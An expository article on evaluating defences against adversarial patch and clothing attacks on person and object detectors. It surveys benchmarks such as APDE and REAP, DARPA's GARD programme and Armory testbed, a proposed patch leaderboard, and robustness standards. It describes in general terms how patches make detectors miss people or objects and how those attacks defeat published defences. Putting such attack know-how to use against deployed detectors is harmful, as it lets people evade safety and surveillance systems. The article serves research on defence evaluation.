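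Adaptive attacks became normal because researchers kept breaking published defences. Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guidance for reviewers as well as developers, and a year later Tramèr and colleagues called adaptive attacks the "de facto standard" for evaluating defences.

Conferences don't consistently require adaptive attacks. CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, published PAD in 2024 without one. SAC, published there in 2022, included one, but Zheng and colleagues later used the same method to get past it. A reviewer can easily check whether a paper contains an adaptive attack, but someone has to build a better attack to find out whether the one in the paper is any good.

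Other defaults were first chosen for convenience. Thys and colleagues used the Inria photographs because they show whole pedestrians, which made it easier to put a patch in a consistent place. Zheng and colleagues then chose Inria and COCO for their APDE benchmark because these were already the main datasets in work on attacks and defences. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) still used the same pair. AdvPatch probably became a default because it came early. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* describes it as the first attack on person detection.

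The IoU threshold of 0.5 predates all of these attacks. The organisers of PASCAL VOC deliberately set it low to allow for inaccuracies in hand-drawn boxes. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM* (2026) now calls it "the standard detection criterion".

Winter and colleagues list the test settings of 12 recent attacks on detectors. Eleven were tested on a YOLO model, and seven on COCO or its subset of people. Metrics are less consistent, since five papers report only a success rate. Three of the four patch attacks in the list were tested only on YOLO models, which makes them hard to compare with PBCAT, because Li and colleagues left YOLO out of their tests.

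Defaults make it possible to compare new results with old ones, but two evaluations that use the same dataset may not be the same test. The OSFD evaluation, for example, used only 2,000 images from PASCAL VOC.

### Two benchmarks with a gap between them

Two recent benchmarks tried to standardize these evaluations, but they cover mostly different parts of the problem. The table also includes REAP, an older traffic-sign benchmark by Hingun and colleagues.

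| | Zheng and colleagues (APDE, 2025) | Winter and colleagues (2026) | Hingun and colleagues (REAP, 2022) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | Patches, mostly on people | Digital changes to the whole image | Patches on traffic signs |
| Defences | Nine that find or remove patches, two with proofs | Adversarial training | Adversarial training on patches |
| Photographs | Inria and COCO | PASCAL VOC | Street scenes |
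| Printed patterns | A small test | None | A check of how realistic the rendering is |

Winter and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out patches and physical attacks. The success of a physical attack depends on printing, lighting and camera angle, which a digital benchmark can't standardise. Patches are visible by design, and their drawbacks for the attacker depend on size, shape and how natural they look, so the usual measures of small pixel changes don't apply.

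The first reason is weaker than it used to be, because REAP and driving simulators can reproduce much of the variation in lighting and angle. The second reason is a good argument against ranking patches and faint changes in one table, but patches could still have their own table. Winter and colleagues seem to agree, since they list a standard framework for patches and physical attacks as future work.

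Their benchmark also lacks any attack designed purely to hide objects, because no recent one within its scope had public code. This gap matters here because hiding objects is the usual aim of a printed attack.

APDE leaves out adversarial training. Zheng and colleagues sort defences without proofs into three groups, depending on whether they detect patches, use prior knowledge of what patches look like, or use generative models. Adversarial training doesn't fit into any of them. The computation required may also have discouraged its inclusion. The same patch remover can process images for all 11 of APDE's detectors, but each detector needs its own adversarial training. If each took the 44 hours that PBCAT needed for Faster R-CNN, training all 11 would take about 20 days on eight graphics cards, not including the time to optimise new patches.

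REAP comes closest to filling the gap, because Hingun and colleagues trained detectors on patches and then optimised new patches against the trained detectors. But it covers only traffic signs. No benchmark available by late 2026 appears to test person detectors this way with both patches and clothing.

Newer work focuses on making attacks easier to compare. *AdvScene* (2026) argues that evaluation of physical attacks remains limited and proposes a scene-based framework. The *Unified Evaluation Framework* (October 2026) sets common rules for detectors and vision-language models, which take images and text as input and can give an object's position in words. It counts an attack as successful if the person with the patch evades detection at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and, for ordinary detectors, a confidence threshold of 0.5. It includes a separate test on 999 street images from the driverless-car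 company Waymo. Fixing the confidence threshold improves on using AP50 alone, and a benchmark for adversarially trained detectors could adopt the same rule.

### DARPA's attempt at independent testing

In most papers, the people who attack a defence also invented it, so they have an interest in its success. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to separate these roles in a programme called GARD. Its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), set out a four-year plan in which some teams would build defences, another would build a testbed and supply reference attacks, and a government evaluator would devise the scenarios and run the tests. An organisation chosen to build defences could not also work on the testbed.

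The plan was to test defences only against published attacks, and the teams were not allowed to develop new ones for their research. The testbed team could adapt published attacks to each scenario, but a new defence sometimes fails only against an unpublished attack.

DARPA also did something that is rare in this field and set numerical goals. It defined two ratios:

$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}\qquad\qquad\text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

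$N$ is the undefended model's score without an attack, and $P$ is its score under attack. $M$ and $B$ are the scores under attack of the new defence and an existing one, such as Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. DFOM is therefore the share of the damage that the new defence undoes, and DIBD compares the new defence's gain with the existing one's.

For images, the goals were a DFOM above 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. The goals for DIBD were 1.3, 2 and 3. PBCAT was not part of GARD, but we can estimate how it would have done from Li and colleagues' AP50 figures for Faster R-CNN, with AdvOD as the existing defence.

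| Attack | DFOM | DIBD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvPatch | 0.684 | 2.14 |
| AdvTexture | 0.696 | 1.98 |
| AdvCaT | 0.652 | 1.43 |

PBCAT would have passed the first phase comfortably, narrowly failed the second, and fallen far short of the third, which suggests how ambitious DARPA was in 2019.

The ratios also have problems. On FCOS, AdvOD did worse under AdvPatch than ordinary training, so $B-P$ is negative. PBCAT's DIBD is therefore −0.17, even though PBCAT beat AdvOD by 28 points. A good existing defence can also make the goal unreachable. Under AdvTexture, even a defence that restored Faster R-CNN's full clean score would have a DIBD of only 2.8.

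DARPA warned that a simpler measure, $N-M$, could be gamed by using a weak attack. DFOM can be gamed in the same way, so how demanding a numerical goal is depends on the attack used. For example, with T-SEA patches made on the undefended Faster R-CNN, PBCAT's DFOM would be about 0.92.

### What Armory tested

The testbed, Armory, was the most visible result. According to DARPA (2021), Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research worked on it and related tools. Google contributed a set of "test dummies", defences already known to be broken, so researchers could practise finding their flaws.

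Armory's *Scenarios* describes four tests for object detectors in still images:

| Scenario | Images | What the attacker may do | Adaptive attacks planned? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xView | Satellite photographs | Add a patch smaller than 100 by 100 pixels | Yes |
| APRICOT | Photographs of printed patches | Nothing new, as the patches are already printed | No |
| DAPRICOT | Photographs containing green screens | Replace the green screen with a patch | Yes |
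| CARLA | Simulated driving scenes with green screens | Replace the green screen with a patch | Yes |

The green screens are a compromise between pasting patches into images and printing them. For DAPRICOT, a team photographed screens of three shapes in 15 scenes, at three distances, three heights and three angles, and recorded the lighting. Software can then insert any patch and adjust it to look roughly like a printed one, so an evaluator can optimise a new patch against each defence without going back outdoors.

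The CARLA scenario reports missed objects, false objects and wrong labels separately, as well as mAP. Separating these errors avoids much of the confusion over what counts as a successful attack.

It's less clear who wrote the adaptive attacks. The 2019 call made the testbed team responsible for reference attacks, while Armory's documentation says that adaptive attacks "will be performed" but doesn't say who would design them. This matters because the strength of the attack can vary within the same scenario. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives the following mAP figures, in per cent, for undefended Faster R-CNN detectors.

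| Simulated scenes | No attack | Robust DPatch, 2,000 steps | Adversarial Patch, 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Street level (test set) | 79 | 72 | 38 |
| Overhead (development set) | 65 | 43 | 5 |

Each row comes from only 20 images, but the gaps are too large for the small sample to explain. On street scenes, Adversarial Patch raised the number of false objects per image from 4 to 43 and the share of missed objects from 16% to 40%. Someone who ran only Robust DPatch on the same scenes would conclude that patches hardly matter at street level.

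Armory's baseline defence for these detectors was JPEG compression, but its score under the stronger attack is missing. According to the documentation, the attack needed gradients that the defence's software didn't fully provide. BPDA, the standard workaround, had been available since 2018. Such a gap in a well-funded testbed makes similar gaps in the work of small research groups less surprising.

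### What became of GARD

GARD was due to wind down in the 2024 fiscal year. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme that year and nothing for 2025. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

Two Six Labs' *Armory open-source strategy* explains that the company copied Armory's code for JATIC, a testing project run by that office, and then changed it radically. The result is a public package called armory-library. Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library* describes it as the successor to the GARD version, which would get no further development.

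The public page for DARPA's GARD programme lists the software and datasets but gives no scores against the 2019 goals. GARD therefore left researchers with useful tools but no public ranking for comparing new defences.

DARPA has since started another programme, SABER. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), it will form a red team, a group whose job is to attack AI systems, and produce a reusable toolkit. A standing red team could devise attacks that a library of published ones lacks, though it would work mainly for the military.

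### What a RobustBench for patches would need

Image classification already has a public leaderboard for robust models, RobustBench, which fixes both the threat model and the attack. In its best-known ranking, the attacker may change each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 picture by at most 8/255. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and one uses no gradients. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. Researchers still refer to RobustBench and AutoAttack, as *VanillaBench* (2026) does in its study of how much accuracy models lose when they are made robust.

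RobustBench works partly because it generally excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation on each input, since testing them with a fixed attack can badly overestimate their robustness. It also accepts results from stronger attacks, so a model's score can fall after publication. Adversarially trained models usually meet the conditions for inclusion, so a similar ranking for patch attacks could sensibly start with adversarially trained detectors.

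The organisers would first have to define which patches are permitted. A single number is enough to limit an L-infinity attack, but patches need rules on size, count, position and reuse.

They might also want a limit on how far each pixel can change. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested such a limit in a driving simulator. Unrestricted patches lowered a detector's AP50 from 43.3% to zero, and patches limited to changes of 8/255 still lowered it to 4.2%. So even a strict limit may not weaken an attack much, at least in a simulator. A limit on pixel changes is also a poor guide to how visible an attack is. Winter and colleagues found that OSFD changed pixels by at most 7 levels, yet it scored worse on LPIPS, a measure designed to match what people notice, than an EBAD attack that changed them by up to 10.

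The organisers would also have to agree on how software places the patch in the scene. REAP's method and Armory's green screens are both workable for flat patches, but neither would work for a whole outfit.

Choosing the attack would be the hardest part. AutoAttack is designed for classifiers, which all give one set of class scores per image. Detectors' outputs vary more, so a single loss may not suit them all. The CARLA results also show that two reasonable patch attacks can differ by 34 points of mAP on the same detector. A patch ranking could start by scoring each detector on its worst result from several attacks and, like RobustBench, let outsiders lower that score by finding a better patch.

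Developers would probably tune their training to the official attacks, as they already do with AdvPatch and the Inria photographs. But a ranking that accepts new attacks at least gives someone a reason to expose this tuning.

### Official standards and law

Companies could demand such tests from their suppliers, but there is little sign that they have. Xu and colleagues cite a comment that the security conference Black Hat was reluctant to accept talks on fooling cameras because industry "hasn't cared much". The four official texts below don't prescribe a patch test or set a minimum robustness score.

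**ISO/IEC 24029** is the international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. It also describes a general process in which the tester states a robustness goal, plans and runs the tests, and interprets the results. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which try to prove that a network behaves acceptably for every input in a stated range. The user chooses the range and decides what is acceptable. Part 2 is of limited practical help here because such proofs are hard to obtain for large detectors under unrestricted patches.

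NIST AI 100-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a voluntary guide to the terminology of attacks and defences. The 2025 edition lists adversarial training among the main defences against altered inputs. It says that defences need to be evaluated against strong adaptive attacks and refers readers to researchers' published guidelines for the details, so on this point the official text follows the researchers' norm.

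**Article 15 of the EU AI Act**, adopted in 2024, legally requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err, which would include an adversarial patch. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but it doesn't specify any.

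Much therefore depends on the supporting standards, which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing. A developer who follows a standard that the EU has formally adopted for this purpose is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, partly because these standards weren't ready. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to ordinary cars, which come under separate EU vehicle-approval rules, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it makes new rules for AI in vehicles.

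**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It calls for developers to set safety requirements for the AI components, test the components and use the evidence to argue that the system is acceptably safe. A carmaker could include patch tests in that argument, but it would have to choose the attacks and the pass mark itself.
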